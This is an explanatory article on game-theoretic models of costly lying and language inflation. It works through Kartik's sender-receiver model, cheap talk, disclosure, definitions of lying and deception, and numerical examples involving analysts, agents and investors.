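# Costly lying and language inflation: why a partial penalty on false claims produces systematic exaggeration

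## The speaker, the listener and the cost of a false claim

Costly lying, a topic in the economics of communication, concerns a speaker who knows something a listener does not and gains if the listener overrates it. The speaker also loses something by lying, and loses more for a bigger lie. Economists study this with game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on one another. In their models, almost every such speaker exaggerates, a pattern called language inflation. A listener who understands the speaker's position discounts what he hears.

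Stock analysts are the usual example. An analyst at a brokerage firm studies a company and publishes a recommendation on its shares. Sometimes the firm also underwrites those shares, earning fees for placing them with investors, so it wants its clients to buy. Analysts in that position tend to publish inflated recommendations, according to the finance research that Kartik (2008) uses as the motivating case in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*. But accuracy also helps an analyst's present salary and later reputation, so the analyst has reason to praise the company, but not too much. Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani (2007), in *Credulity, lies, and costly talk*, add the example of an academic adviser who writes an overly positive letter to get a student a better job than the student deserves.

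In Kartik's model, the analyst is the sender and the investor is the receiver. The analyst's type, t, is her private knowledge about the shares, expressed as a number from 0 (worthless) to 1 (excellent). She makes a claim, m, and the investor then takes an action, a, such as choosing how much money to invest. Every claim has a literal meaning, which is the value it states in ordinary language, even if a wary investor infers a different value. "The quality is 0.8" and "you should believe the quality is 0.8" have the same literal meaning, and the model allows many such wordings for each value.

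### What each side wants

Two formulas describe the preferences:

Receiver's payoff: −(a − t)²

Sender's payoff: −(a − t − b)² − k(m − t)²

Both payoffs are losses, so the highest possible payoff is zero. The investor wants his action to match the true quality, t. If he is unsure of t, his best action is the average of the values he thinks possible, because his loss is squared. For example, if he knows only that t is between 0.8 and 1, with all values equally likely, he chooses 0.9.

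The first term of the sender's payoff contains the bias, b, which measures how far above the true quality she wants the investor's action to be. If the true quality is 0.5 and the bias is 0.2, she wants him to act as though the quality were 0.7. She does not want him to act as though it were 1, so her interests partly overlap with his.

The second term is the lying cost. It depends on the distance between the claim and the truth, and the cost intensity, k, sets its weight relative to the rest of the payoff. An honest claim costs nothing, a small lie costs very little, and a lie twice as large costs four times as much. This quadratic form is one case of Kartik's general model, which requires only that each type have a claim with the lowest cost, in the leading case the true one, and that each further step away from it add more to the cost than the last. The investor's payoff does not contain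 m, so he cares about the analyst's claim only for what it reveals about t.

Suppose the true quality is 0.5, the bias is 0.2, the cost intensity is 1, and the investor is credulous, meaning that he takes every claim literally. If the analyst says 0.5, the investor acts on 0.5, which is 0.2 below what she wants, and she loses 0.04. If she says 0.6, he acts on 0.6. She then loses 0.01 because his action is still too low and 0.01 in lying cost, for a total of 0.02. Exaggerating halves her loss, but the investor loses 0.01, when he would have lost nothing had she been honest.

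An investor who understood this would stop taking her at her word, and then her best claim might change as well. Game theorists call the point where such adjustments end an equilibrium. It consists of a rule for the sender (which claim to make at each quality) and a rule for the receiver (which action to take after each claim). Neither side can gain by changing only its own rule, and the receiver's beliefs match what the sender actually does. Complete honesty and complete trust do not form an equilibrium, because the analyst in the example gains by raising her claim from 0.5 to 0.6. If the sender never makes a certain claim in equilibrium, the receiver can't work out from her behaviour what that claim would mean, so the theorist has to assume what he would believe on hearing it.

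Equilibria differ in how much they reveal. In a separating equilibrium, different types make different claims, so the receiver can work out the truth even if the claims are false. If an analyst were known to add 0.1 to every quality, for example, the investor could subtract it. Pooling means that several types make the same claim. When every company above 0.8 gets the same "strong buy", the investor cannot tell excellent companies from good ones, so he acts on their average quality.

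Kartik defines inflation by comparing the claim a sender makes in equilibrium with the claim she would make if the receiver already knew her type. With the payoffs above, she would then tell the truth, because a lie could only lower her payoff. Any m above t is therefore inflated language.

### Free talk and impossible lies

Before the work on lying costs, most theory sat at one of two extremes, with k equal to zero or, in effect, to infinity.

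*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analysed the case in which false claims carry no penalty, now called cheap talk. It found that a biased sender reports, in effect, only which of several intervals contains the truth. If all qualities are equally likely and the bias is 0.1, the analyst can credibly say only "below 0.3" or "above 0.3". The investor chooses 0.15 after the first claim and 0.65 after the second. An analyst whose company is exactly at 0.3 would like him to choose 0.4, which is equally far from both, so she is indifferent between the two claims. Once the bias reaches one quarter, no claim carries any information, and the investor acts on his prior beliefs.

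When lying carries no penalty, words also have no fixed meaning. *Lying and Deception in Games* (Sobel, 2019) shows in a short lemma that if the messages in any equilibrium of a cheap-talk game are exchanged among themselves, and the receiver reinterprets them accordingly, the result is another equilibrium with the same actions at every quality. An analyst could say "sell" for her best companies and "buy" for her worst, and an investor who knew the code would do just as well. Because high and low words are interchangeable in this theory, it cannot explain why analysts' recommendations err on the high side. A lying cost removes this problem by tying each claim to the value it literally states.

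At the other extreme, speakers can stay silent but cannot lie. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) and *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) began the study of this case, called verifiable disclosure. In Milgrom's model, buyers assume that any information a salesman withholds is unfavourable to his product. The seller of the best product therefore discloses its quality. Buyers then infer that a silent seller has something worse, which gives the next-best seller reason to disclose too, and the process continues until buyers know the quality of every product. Economists call this unravelling. They usually justify ruling out lies on the grounds that penalties for perjury, false advertising and breach of warranty are certain and heavy enough that a false report is never worthwhile.

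So a sender with a large bias reveals nothing in cheap-talk models and everything in disclosure models, and the two differ only in the cost of lying. Kartik's model covers the cases in between. It does not fully reach the disclosure case, because the payoffs above require the sender to name an exact value, whereas sellers in disclosure models may stay silent. Kartik therefore adds a version in which silence has no cost, and shows that it has equilibria in which the receiver treats silence as a sign of the lowest quality and no sender gains by staying silent.

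### Where the cost comes from

A lying cost is anything the sender loses by stating a value other than the true one. Kartik names three sources.

Random audits are one source of this cost. A tax authority checks a few returns at random and fines those who have misreported. Taxpayers don't know whether they will be audited, so the expected cost of a lie is the fine multiplied by the probability of an audit. If one return in ten is audited and the fine is 5 times the squared misstatement, then k is 0.5. Doubling either the fine or the audit rate raises k to 1. Kartik points out that with a fixed chance of detection, the cost has the required shape whenever fines rise more than proportionally with the size of the misstatement.

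Falsifying can also take work. A manager who wants to overstate the firm's profits must spend time on the accounts or use up real resources, and bears this loss whether or not anyone checks. The need for such work also suggests a second reading of the model, in which the sender must submit evidence, t is what the evidence truly shows, and m is what it shows after tampering.

The last source is a dislike of lying itself, which experimenters have observed in people who faced no penalty. It fits the formula less well than the other two, because the cost in the model depends only on the truth and the literal content of the claim. That is plainly right for an auditor's fine, but a person's conscience may work differently. A referee who calls an ordinary student "outstanding", knowing that every reader will discount the word, may feel that she hasn't really lied. Kartik acknowledges this and leaves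 it for later work. His model describes people who object to saying something literally untrue, however the audience interprets it.

Several sources can contribute to k at once. In the analyst's case, Kartik interprets k mainly as the share of her pay and prospects that depends on accurate forecasts, though regulation may add to it. An analyst rewarded only for accuracy would have a high k, and one rewarded only for sales would have a k near zero.

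### Lies that deceive nobody

The theory of inflated language needs to distinguish lying from deceiving, though everyday speech treats them as nearly the same. Sobel defines a lie as a claim whose accepted meaning excludes what the speaker believes to be true. To recognise a lie, an observer must know the language and what the speaker believed, but need not know anything about the audience. A speaker deceives when she causes the audience to believe something she knows is wrong.

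Many philosophers would object that a lie also requires an intention to deceive. Sobel answers with an experiment by Coleman and Kay, who wrote eight short stories and asked people whether the statement in each was a lie. The stories varied whether the statement was false, whether the speaker thought it was false, and whether the speaker meant to deceive. All three features influenced the answers, but the speaker's belief mattered most. The four statements that people most often called lies were the four that the speaker thought were false.

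Lying and deception can each occur without the other. Sobel's example of a lie without deception is the inflated letter of recommendation. If every referee overstates and every reader corrects for it by the right amount, readers still form accurate beliefs even though the letters are false. A seller can also deceive without lying, by mentioning only the favourable facts and leaving the buyer to draw the wrong conclusion.

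Sobel defines deception broadly. A message deceives if some other available message would have left the receiver closer to the truth. Formally, the belief it produces must be a blend of the belief that the other message would have produced and a belief that rules out the truth. Suppose half of all shares are good and half bad, and an analyst says "buy" for every good one and for half of the bad ones. An investor who knows her habits concludes from "buy" that the share is good with probability two thirds, which is accurate over many recommendations. But when the share is bad, "buy" is still deceptive in Sobel's sense, because he would have known it was bad if she had said "sell".

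Kartik and colleagues define deception more narrowly, as inducing a false belief and exploiting it. They do not count a belief that is merely imprecise, such as a poker player's belief about an opponent who sometimes bluffs. By their definition, the investor in the example is not deceived, since his estimate of two thirds is correct given all he knows. The disagreement matters less for inflated claims than it may seem. Under both definitions, an inflated claim deceives a credulous receiver who takes it literally, but not a receiver who can work out the exact truth from it.

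Sobel also defines a "charade" as a message that the sender would not have chosen if the receiver had already known the truth. An inflated claim that the receiver decodes perfectly fits this definition, and the sender incurs the penalty for lying even though the claim misleads nobody.

### How the idea developed

The models grew out of work on falsified accounts. *Optimal Contracts Under Costly State Falsification* (Lacker and Weinberg, 1989) examines which contract two parties should sign to share a risk when one has a fixed income and the other has a varying income that he can misreport at a cost. For a broad class of costs, under the best contract that gives no reason to falsify, the payment does not depend on the reported income when it is low and changes less than one for one with it when it is high. The best contract overall may still involve some falsification.

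In the same year, Stein (1989), in *Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms*, modelled the receiver as an entire stock market. His managers can raise this year's earnings at the expense of next year's, for instance by selling assets too early or skimping on service to clients. This destroys value, and outsiders cannot observe it directly. But outsiders expect it and subtract the right amount, so share prices are correct. The managers still do it, because if the market expected no manipulation, each of them would have an incentive to manipulate. Stein compares their position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides would prefer an outcome that neither can sustain.

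Lying costs entered the theory of cheap talk in the early 2000s. Kartik (2004), in *Information Transmission with Cheap and Almost-Cheap Talk*, a draft whose first version dates from November 2003, gave the sender both a channel where words were free and one where misreporting was costly. The 2007 article by Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani and Kartik's later article then treated the costly claim in general terms, and both work through the quadratic payoffs given above. They differ in one assumption. The 2007 article sets no upper limit on how good the truth can be or how much a sender can claim, which suits an analyst forecasting a share price, while Kartik's later article restores the scale that stops at 1.

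## Why every speaker exaggerates when claims have no upper limit

Suppose the analyst forecasts a company's profit for next year, in millions of dollars. Her type, t, is the profit she expects. Profit has no upper limit, and no lower limit because losses are possible, so she can always claim a higher or lower number. Let her bias, b, be 0.5, or half a million dollars.

### A small lie costs almost nothing

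Suppose the cost intensity, k, is 1 and the investor believes every forecast. If the analyst tells the truth, she loses 0.25, because his action is 0.5 below the one she wants. If she adds 0.01 to her forecast, that loss shrinks by 0.0099, which is 99 times the 0.0001 penalty for the lie.

The squared penalty causes this imbalance because its slope is zero at the truth. A small lie of size x brings a gain of roughly 2bx and a penalty of kx², so halving the lie halves the gain but cuts the penalty to a quarter. Raising k therefore cannot make honesty stable, because some exaggeration is always small enough for the gain to exceed the penalty. With k at 100, exaggerating by 0.01 brings a penalty slightly larger than the gain, but exaggerating by 0.001 brings a gain almost ten times the penalty.

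Kartik uses the same comparison to prove a stronger result, which also covers wary investors. Consider an equilibrium in which each expected profit leads to a different claim, and higher profits lead to higher claims. Suppose an analyst who expects 10 says 10. An analyst who expects 9.99 would abandon her own claim and say 10 too, because the investor would take her for the better type and she would face almost no penalty. Understatement fails for a similar reason. If an analyst who expects 10 said 9, one who expects 9.99 would have to say less than 9. She would do better to say 9, which is closer to the truth and would make the investor think she expects 10. Every type therefore claims more than the truth in an equilibrium of this kind.

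### How far claims rise

Write ρ(t) for the claim that type t makes. The investor knows this rule, so when he hears the claim ρ(s), he concludes that the profit will be s and acts on s. An analyst whose true type is t can pass for type s by making that claim. Her payoff is then:

−(s − t − b)² − k(ρ(s) − t)²

In equilibrium her best choice must be s = t, which means making her own type's claim. Passing for a slightly higher type must therefore bring no gain. Suppose she raises s above t by a tiny amount, δ. The investor's action rises by δ, which is worth 2bδ to her. Her claim rises by ρ′(t)δ, where ρ′(t) is the rate at which claims climb as the true profit climbs, and each extra unit of claim costs her 2k(ρ(t) − t). Setting the gain equal to the cost gives:

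ρ′(t) = b / [k(ρ(t) − t)]

This is a differential equation, which links a quantity to its own rate of change. The term ρ(t) − t is the inflation. When inflation is small, exaggerating a little more adds little to the penalty, so the claims of neighbouring types must lie far apart to stop each type from copying the next. As inflation grows, the added penalty rises and the claims can lie closer together.

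If every type inflates by the same amount, claims rise one for one with the truth, so ρ′(t) equals 1. The equation then has one solution:

ρ(t) = t + b/k

When b is 0.5 and k is 1, the analyst adds 0.5 to every forecast, so she claims 10.5 when she expects a profit of 10. If k falls to 0.1, she adds 5 and claims 15.

So far the calculation rules out only small deviations. To check larger ones, put ρ(s) = s + b/k into the payoff and write d for s − t, the distance between the type she imitates and her own. The payoff becomes −(d − b)² − k(d + b/k)². When the squares are multiplied out, the terms in 2bd cancel, which leaves:

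−b² − b²/k − (1 + k)d²

Only the last term depends on d, and it is never positive, so the speaker never gains by imitating another type, however large the difference between them. When k is 1, for example, imitating a type one unit higher would make her worse off by 2. Because the scale has no ends, every possible claim is one that some type makes, so the investor can interpret any claim he hears.

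### Why a weaker penalty costs the speaker more

The other two terms are the losses the analyst bears in equilibrium. She loses b² because the investor subtracts b/k, learns the true figure and acts on it, when she would have liked him to act on t + b. She loses b²/k as the direct cost of her lie. With b at 0.5, the amounts are:

| Cost intensity (k) | Inflation (b/k) | Lying cost (b²/k) |
|---|---|---|
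| 10 | 0.05 | 0.025 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | 5 | 2.5 |
| 0.01 | 50 | 25 |

The investor loses nothing in any row. A tenfold cut in the penalty parameter k makes the lie ten times larger, and the analyst's total penalty also grows tenfold. At the margin, raising the investor's belief by one more unit is always worth 2b to her, so she exaggerates until raising her claim by one more unit would add 2b to her penalty. This marginal penalty starts at zero and rises in proportion to the lie. When k is small, the lie has to be large before the marginal penalty reaches 2b, and the total penalty builds up over the whole lie.

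Some costs of lying are losses to society, while others only transfer money. Society loses the hours a manager spends falsifying accounts, but a fine goes to the treasury.

With a weak enough penalty, the analyst would be better off if she could not speak. An investor who hears nothing acts on the average profit, so the analyst's expected loss is b² plus the variance of profit, which is the average squared distance between profit and its mean. If she sends inflated forecasts, her expected loss is b² + b²/k. When k is 0.1 and the variance is below 2.5, she would therefore commit to silence if she could do so before learning the profit.

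Bertomeu and Cheynel (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *Truth and Deception* with a different model. Their sender wants the receiver's belief to be as high as possible, reports in a language that describes her information imperfectly, and also bears a cost for misleading him. As the lying cost shrinks towards zero, her reports come to reveal all she knows, but the inflation and her total cost grow without limit. They argue that such a sender would probably refuse to communicate if she could.

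### The trap for the honest speaker

The analyst does worse if she stops inflating, because the investor subtracts the usual inflation even from an honest claim. Suppose k is 1, and she expects a profit of 10 and says 10. The investor subtracts the usual 0.5 and acts on 9.5, one unit below the action she wants. Her loss is 1, whereas her total loss from the usual claim of 10.5 would have been 0.5. If k is 0.1, he subtracts 5 from her honest 10 and acts on 5. Her loss is then 30.25, compared with 2.75 if she had made the usual claim of 15.

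In general, telling the truth multiplies her loss by 1 + 1/k. Honesty therefore increases her loss most when the penalty for lying is weakest, because the investor then expects the largest lies.

Honesty met with trust would cost her only 0.25, but that pair of strategies is not an equilibrium.

The company managers in Stein's model are in the same trap, and how much they manipulate earnings in equilibrium depends on how strongly shareholders react to reported earnings. Shareholders learn little from the current earnings of a start-up whose main product does not exist yet, so inflating those earnings does little for its share price. Current earnings predict more about a mature firm, so its managers have more reason to inflate them. In the forecasting example, the investor's reaction is fixed, because raising the forecast by one unit always raises the investor's action by one unit.

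Kartik compares the waste to what Spence (1973) found in education in *Job Market Signaling*. In Spence's model, people may go to school to prove that they are able, even if they learn nothing useful there. Autor's *Education, Human Capital, and Labor Market Signaling* gives a numerical example. Able workers produce 2 and the others produce 1, with or without schooling. A year of school costs an able worker 0.5 and anyone else 1, perhaps because able people find studying easier. Employers pay 2 to workers with slightly more than one year of school and 1 to the rest. Able workers attend because schooling raises their pay by 1 and costs them just over 0.5. The others don't attend because it would cost them more than 1.

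Employers can now tell the two groups apart, but total output is the same as before. Suppose half the workers are able. If nobody attended school, everyone would earn the average, 1.5. Schooling leaves both groups worse off, because the able earn 2 but spend a little over 0.5 on school, so they end up just below 1.5, and the others earn 1.

In both models, signals reveal private information because a strong signal costs the better type less. School is easier for an able worker, and a forecast of 15 is a smaller lie for an analyst who expects 12 than for one who expects 8. But only able workers bear the cost of school, whereas every analyst bears a cost of b²/k. If each year of school cost half as much, employers would have to require twice as many years, and able workers' total cost would stay the same. Lowering the cost of lying instead raises the analyst's total cost, because she tells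 a bigger lie and the cost grows with the square of the lie.

### How general the result is

The example relies on squared losses, but Kartik and colleagues prove that equilibria of this kind exist under much broader conditions. The truth and the available claims must have no upper limit, because the highest types on a scale with a maximum would have no room to exaggerate. The sender must gain from being thought slightly better than she is, and that gain must be bounded. She must also have a single best claim if the receiver already knows her type, and when lying is costly that claim is the truth. The marginal cost of exaggerating must not shrink toward zero as lies grow, but any k above zero is enough.

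The result also requires two conditions, which economists call single crossing. A higher type must gain more than a lower type from a slight improvement in the listener's belief about her, and she must face a smaller added penalty for raising her claim. Squared losses satisfy both conditions.

Single crossing turns the local calculation into a complete proof. Suppose an analyst expects 10 and considers making the claim that belongs to 8. For an analyst who expects 8, the gain from the better belief that a slightly higher claim would bring exactly equals the extra penalty. The first analyst gains more from the better belief and faces a smaller extra penalty, so she prefers a higher claim. The same is true at every claim below her own. At every claim above her own, the comparison reverses and she prefers a lower one.

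A scale with no lower limit might suit an expert reporting a group's position on an ideological spectrum. For this case, Kartik and colleagues also assume that the losses depend only on the distance between the outcome and the one the sender prefers. They then show that a separating equilibrium with inflated claims exists, but not that it is unique. In the forecasting example, the differential equation also has solutions in which inflation is above b/k everywhere and shrinks towards it as the expected profit rises. Adding b/k to every forecast is therefore the smallest inflation that separates all the types.

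Equilibria in which the receiver learns only a range of values can also exist, at least in some special cases. Kartik and colleagues point to known examples in a closely related model, where lying carries no penalty and a few receivers are credulous. They find these examples unsatisfying because each depends on the receiver forming implausible beliefs after a claim that no speaker was expected to make.

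### When the scale has a bottom

Property prices cannot fall below zero, but they have no obvious maximum. If an estate agent admits that her property is worth nothing, the buyer believes the worst, and no other claim could lower his opinion further. There is no lower type (an agent with a less valuable property) for her to set herself apart from, so she has no reason to incur a penalty for lying. Kartik and colleagues show that if the lowest type tells the truth, there is exactly one smooth separating equilibrium, in which every higher type exaggerates.

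For squared losses they solve the equation. Inflation starts at zero and climbs towards b/k without reaching it. If u is the fraction of b/k that inflation has reached, the true value at which this happens is:

t = (b/k) × [−ln(1 − u) − u]

where ln is the natural logarithm. Measure prices in units of $100,000, and let b be 0.5 and k be 1, so that full inflation is $50,000. Inflation reaches half that amount for a property worth about $9,700, nine tenths for one worth about $70,000, and 99 per cent for one worth about $181,000. The climb is steepest at the bottom, where lies are small and therefore cheap. An agent with a plot worth $1,000 calls it about $10,000. With k at 0.1, full inflation is $500,000, and agents reach nine tenths of it only when a property is worth about $700,000.

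A scale with a lowest type also limits the agent's lying cost. For a property worth $100,000, the lying cost is 0.22 when k is 1, 0.64 when k is 0.1 and 0.87 when k is 0.01. It approaches 1 as k approaches zero, even though the claims grow without limit. The lying cost for type t never exceeds 2bt, because each extra unit of belief is worth 2b and the agent has to set herself apart only from the types between zero and her own. On a scale without a lowest type, there are always more types below her, so the lying cost has no limit.

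*Private Languages* (Bertomeu, 2026) finds the same contrast in a related model. Senders are penalized for departing from a private reference point, such as the output of an in-house valuation model that the receiver cannot see. As the penalty for a given departure shrinks toward zero, the receiver comes close to knowing the truth, and the sender's expected total penalty approaches the accumulated value of moving the receiver's action. That value is finite when the range of true values is limited and grows without bound when it is not. With a penalty of exactly zero, the model reverts to cheap talk, where messages reveal only coarse intervals. A vanishingly small penalty therefore leads to a very different outcome from no penalty, and it seems unlikely that real speakers would exaggerate fifty-fold, as in the theory, to avoid a tiny fine.

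### What both sides must know

Kartik assumes that the sender and the receiver both know everything about the game except t, which only the sender knows. The investor can subtract the right amount only if he knows b/k, and the analyst chooses her claim expecting him to know it.

Suppose k is really 0.1 but the listener thinks it is 1. The speaker inflates by 5 and he subtracts only 0.5, so he acts on a figure 4.5 above the truth. His mistake raises her loss from 2.75 to 18.5, because she wanted him to act on a figure only 0.5 above the truth. If she knew about his mistake, she would inflate by only about 0.91, and he would act on a figure about 0.41 too high.

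The receiver does not need to know b and k separately, since he could learn the average gap from a long record of forecasts and actual profits. Bertomeu and Cheynel offer some support for the idea that the two sides could reach equilibrium by adjusting to each other. In their model, if each side repeatedly makes its best response to the other, they converge on the equilibrium, whether the receiver starts by trusting the reports completely or by ignoring them.

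Subtracting the average inflation helps less when analysts have different biases and the investor doesn't know the bias of the one he is hearing. Suppose biases range from 0.4 to 0.6, and each analyst adds her own b/k to her forecast. With k at 1, inflation ranges from 0.4 to 0.6, so subtracting 0.5 leaves an error of at most 0.1. With k at 0.1, inflation ranges from 4 to 6, so a forecast of 15 could mean any profit between 9 and 11. A weak penalty then hurts the investor as well as the analyst. Bertomeu and Cheynel extend their model to a receiver who doesn't know how much the sender gains from a higher belief. They find that a higher lying cost can improve communication by reducing the noise this uncertainty creates, and that in some of these cases both sides prefer that lying has a cost.

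## What happens when claims have a maximum

Many scales have a maximum. Hotels cannot earn more than five stars, and brokers have no recommendation stronger than "strong buy". Suppose again that the analyst rates shares from 0 to 1, that every quality is equally likely, and that she cannot claim more than 1. Her bias, b, is 0.5, and the cost intensity, k, is 1 to begin with.

### Why the claims run out

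When profit forecasts had no upper limit, every analyst could distinguish herself from analysts with slightly worse companies by claiming b/k more than the truth. An analyst whose company has quality 1 cannot exaggerate, because 1 is the highest possible claim, and analysts just below her can exaggerate only slightly. Kartik proves that full separation is therefore impossible at every finite k, however heavy the penalty.

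With squared losses, a short calculation shows why. If every type separates, claims must climb with quality at the rate already derived for the open-ended scale:

ρ′(t) = b / [k(ρ(t) − t)]

An analyst with quality t can inflate by at most 1 − t, so claims must rise with quality at a rate of at least b/[k(1 − t)]. This minimum rate grows without limit as t approaches 1. Between quality 0 and quality t, claims must rise by at least −(b/k) × ln(1 − t), which equals 1 when t is 1 − e^(−k/b). With b at 0.5 and k at 1, claims therefore reach the maximum of 1 by a quality of 0.865 at the latest. Raising k to 4 moves this bound to 0.9997, and the bound stays below 1 for any finite k.

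The theorem covers equilibria in which an analyst with a better company never makes a lower claim. Kartik extends it to all equilibria in cases like this one, where the truth carries the lowest penalty for the worst type.

Full separation can return if claims can exceed the highest true value and k is large enough. Suppose quality is at most 1 but the analyst may claim up to 1.5. With k at 1, the analyst with the best company would claim about 1.47, and each lower type would make her own distinct claim. With k at 0.5, she would need to claim about 1.84, which is over the limit, so full separation fails again. Bertomeu and Cheynel do not limit messages in their model, so that full revelation would be possible if the language were perfect.

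### Low types separate and high types share the top claim

Since full separation fails, some types must make the same claim. Kartik focuses on equilibria with a cutoff, where each type below it makes a different, inflated claim and every type above it claims 1.

Below the cutoff, claims follow the equation above, starting from an honest claim at quality 0, as they did for the estate agents, whose scale had a bottom but no top. The solution is:

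e^(−kρ/b) = 1 − (k/b)(ρ − t)

Ordinary algebra cannot isolate the claim, ρ, but it can isolate the quality:

t = ρ − (b/k)(1 − e^(−kρ/b))

With b at 0.5 and k at 1, the exponential term for a claim of 0.525 is e^(−1.05), or about 0.35, so t is 0.525 − 0.5 × 0.65, or 0.2. An analyst whose company has quality 0.2 therefore claims about 0.525. If the quality is 0.1, she claims 0.35, and if it is 0.3, she claims 0.67.

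The curve reaches the top of the scale at a quality of about 0.57, but analysts stop making distinct claims at a lower quality than that. An analyst with quality 0.5 could reveal her quality by claiming 0.92, for a total loss of 0.43. If she claims 1 instead, her lie is only slightly larger, but the investor takes her company for an average member of the group that claims 1, and her loss falls to 0.34.

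The cutoff, c, is the quality at which the two options are equally good:

b² + k(ρ(c) − c)² = ((1 − c)/2 − b)² + k(1 − c)²

The left side is her loss from separating. The investor learns her true quality, so his action is b lower than she wants, and she incurs the penalty for a lie of size ρ(c) − c. The right side is her loss from claiming 1. The investor then acts on the average quality between c and 1, which is (1 − c)/2 above her true quality, and she incurs the penalty for a lie of size 1 − c.

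With b at 0.5 and k at 1, the cutoff quality is about 0.393. An analyst at that quality can claim 0.79, and the investor will act on 0.393, or she can claim 1, and he will act on 0.696. She loses about 0.41 either way. Analysts with higher qualities gain more from the higher action and face a smaller penalty for claiming 1, so they all claim 1. Those with lower qualities gain less and face a larger penalty, so they claim less than 1.

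Nobody claims anything between 0.79 and 1. To complete the equilibrium, Kartik assumes that an investor who heard a claim in that range, such as 0.9, would attribute it to the cutoff type and act on 0.393. Claiming 0.9 would then bring a larger penalty than claiming 0.79 without raising the investor's estimate.

This gap in the middle of the scale depends on the investor knowing which claim carries the smallest penalty for each type. In Bertomeu's model with private reference points, that claim may differ between two analysts with equally good companies. Reports then fill the space between the lowest and highest ones in use, which closes the gap. Some senders can still cluster at the ends of the scale, including the top.

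In Kartik's equilibrium, only two analysts tell the truth, the one whose company has quality 0 and the one whose company has quality 1. The investor treats the second company as a 0.696, so its analyst loses 0.65. She would lose only 0.25 if he could recognise the company's quality.

### How the penalty changes the outcome

The same calculation for other values of k, with b still at 0.5, gives these results:

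| Cost intensity (k) | Cutoff | Claim at quality 0.1 | Investor's action after a claim of 1 | Investor's average loss | Analyst's average lying cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.083 | 0.083 |
| 0.5 | 0.161 | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.049 | 0.108 |
| 1 | 0.393 | 0.35 | 0.70 | 0.019 | 0.113 |
| 4 | 0.806 | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.0006 | 0.054 |

In the first row, every analyst claims 1 and the investor learns nothing. Whether this happens depends on the analyst with the worst company. If she also claims 1, the investor acts on 0.5, and she loses (b − 0.5)² plus k, the penalty for overstating by the whole length of the scale. If she tells the truth, she loses b². Claiming 1 is at least as good for her when b ≥ k + 1/4, and Kartik proves that an equilibrium of this kind, with one group at the top, reveals nothing exactly when this condition holds.

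Cheap talk becomes useless once b reaches 1/4, so a penalty on false claims makes communication possible for any bias between 1/4 and k + 1/4. With b at 0.5 and k at 1, the investor learns the exact quality of 39 per cent of companies and knows that the rest have a quality above 0.393.

If the analysts at the top form a single group, the cutoff rises with k. The investor then learns everything he would have learned under a weaker penalty, and he can also identify some companies that he couldn't tell apart before because they all received the top claim.

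When k is very large, claims come close to the truth in every equilibrium, including those without a cutoff. The investor's action always lies between 0 and 1, so an honest analyst never loses more than (1 + b)², which is 2.25 here. No analyst would tell a lie that carries a larger penalty than that. This rules out lies greater than 0.15 when k is 100, and greater than 0.015 when k is 10,000.

At the other extreme, as k approaches zero, almost every type claims 1. The analyst's lying cost grew without limit on the open-ended scale, but here it cannot exceed k because no lie can exceed 1. Once everyone claims 1, the average lying cost is k/3, which also approaches zero. In the table, the average lying cost is highest at k = 1, where penalties are moderate and many analysts still incur lying costs to separate.

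### Several groups at the top

An analyst with a small bias may not want to share a claim with much better companies. Suppose b is 0.1. If the analyst at the cutoff claims 1, the investor overestimates her company by half the width of the group that makes the claim. She wants him to overestimate it by only 0.1. If the group is wider than 0.4, his estimate is more than 0.1 above the one she wants. The truth is only 0.1 below it, so she would rather he knew the truth. In general, the lowest group at the top cannot be wider than 4b.

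A single group therefore needs a cutoff of at least 0.6 when b is 0.1. If the penalty is weak, claims reach the maximum at a cutoff well below that. Kartik shows that the types above the cutoff then split into several groups that all claim 1 in different words. One group might say "the quality is 1" and another "the quality is 1, and I would buy these shares myself". Both statements have the same literal value and so carry the same penalty, which makes the choice between them cheap talk. Companies face a similar choice when they add a costless explanation to an earnings figure that is costly to falsify.

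When b is 0.1 and k is 0.05, analysts with quality up to about 0.165 each make a different claim, so the investor can infer their quality. Analysts above that level all make the top claim, but those between 0.165 and 0.38 use one wording and those above 0.38 use another. The investor acts as if quality were 0.27 after the first wording and 0.69 after the second. An analyst with quality 0.38 would like him to act as if it were 0.48, which is halfway between the two, so she is indifferent between the wordings.

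Each group must be 4b wider than the one below it, as in any cheap-talk equilibrium with these payoffs. Once b reaches 1/4, a second group would have to be wider than the whole scale, so only one is possible. When b is 0.1, a single group becomes possible once k reaches about 0.22. Kartik proves that a k of 1/4 is enough for any value of b.

If k falls to 0.005, all analysts claim 1, so an investor learns nothing from the number. He can still tell from the wording whether the company is above or below 0.3, because analysts use one wording below that point and another above it, as in the cheap-talk example with the same bias.

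### Asking the expert or letting her decide

The investor could let the analyst invest his money instead of asking for her opinion. She would then choose t + b, and he would lose b². In *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, Dessein (2002) compared this arrangement with cheap talk and found that, with these payoffs, the decision-maker should delegate whenever cheap talk could convey any information. Lying costs reverse this result. When b is 0.1, the investor's average loss is 0.031 with cheap talk and 0.01 with delegation. If k is 0.25, the group at the top is at most 0.4 wide, so his average loss from listening is at most 0.4³/12, or about 0.005. Kartik proves that communication beats delegation for every bias below 3/16 when k is at least 1/4, and his numerical calculations extend this to all biases.

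### Choosing among cheap-talk equilibria

A tiny lying cost can also help solve an old problem in cheap talk theory, which usually predicts several possible outcomes. With b at 0.1, the analyst reveals whether quality is above 0.3 in one equilibrium. In another, which economists call babbling, she talks at random and the investor ignores her.

Economists often assume that people will reach the most informative equilibrium, because both sides do better in it on average, but an analyst who already knows her company's quality may prefer one in which the investor ignores her. If the quality is 0.4, she wants the investor to act as if it were 0.5, which is what he does when he ignores her. The usual methods of ruling out equilibria don't rule out babbling either, because they only restrict what a listener may believe after an unexpected message. When talk is free, a babbling speaker can use every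 message, so none is unexpected.

In *Selecting Cheap-Talk Equilibria*, Chen, Kartik and Sobel (2008) propose a test called "no incentive to separate". An equilibrium passes if the lowest type does at least as well in it as she would if she could prove her type. Babbling fails when b is 0.1. The analyst with the worst company wants the investor to act on 0.1, but he acts on 0.5, so she loses 0.16. If she could prove that the company was worthless, he would act on 0 and she would lose only 0.01. The equilibrium that divides companies at 0.3 passes, because he acts on 0.15 after the low message and she loses 0.0025.

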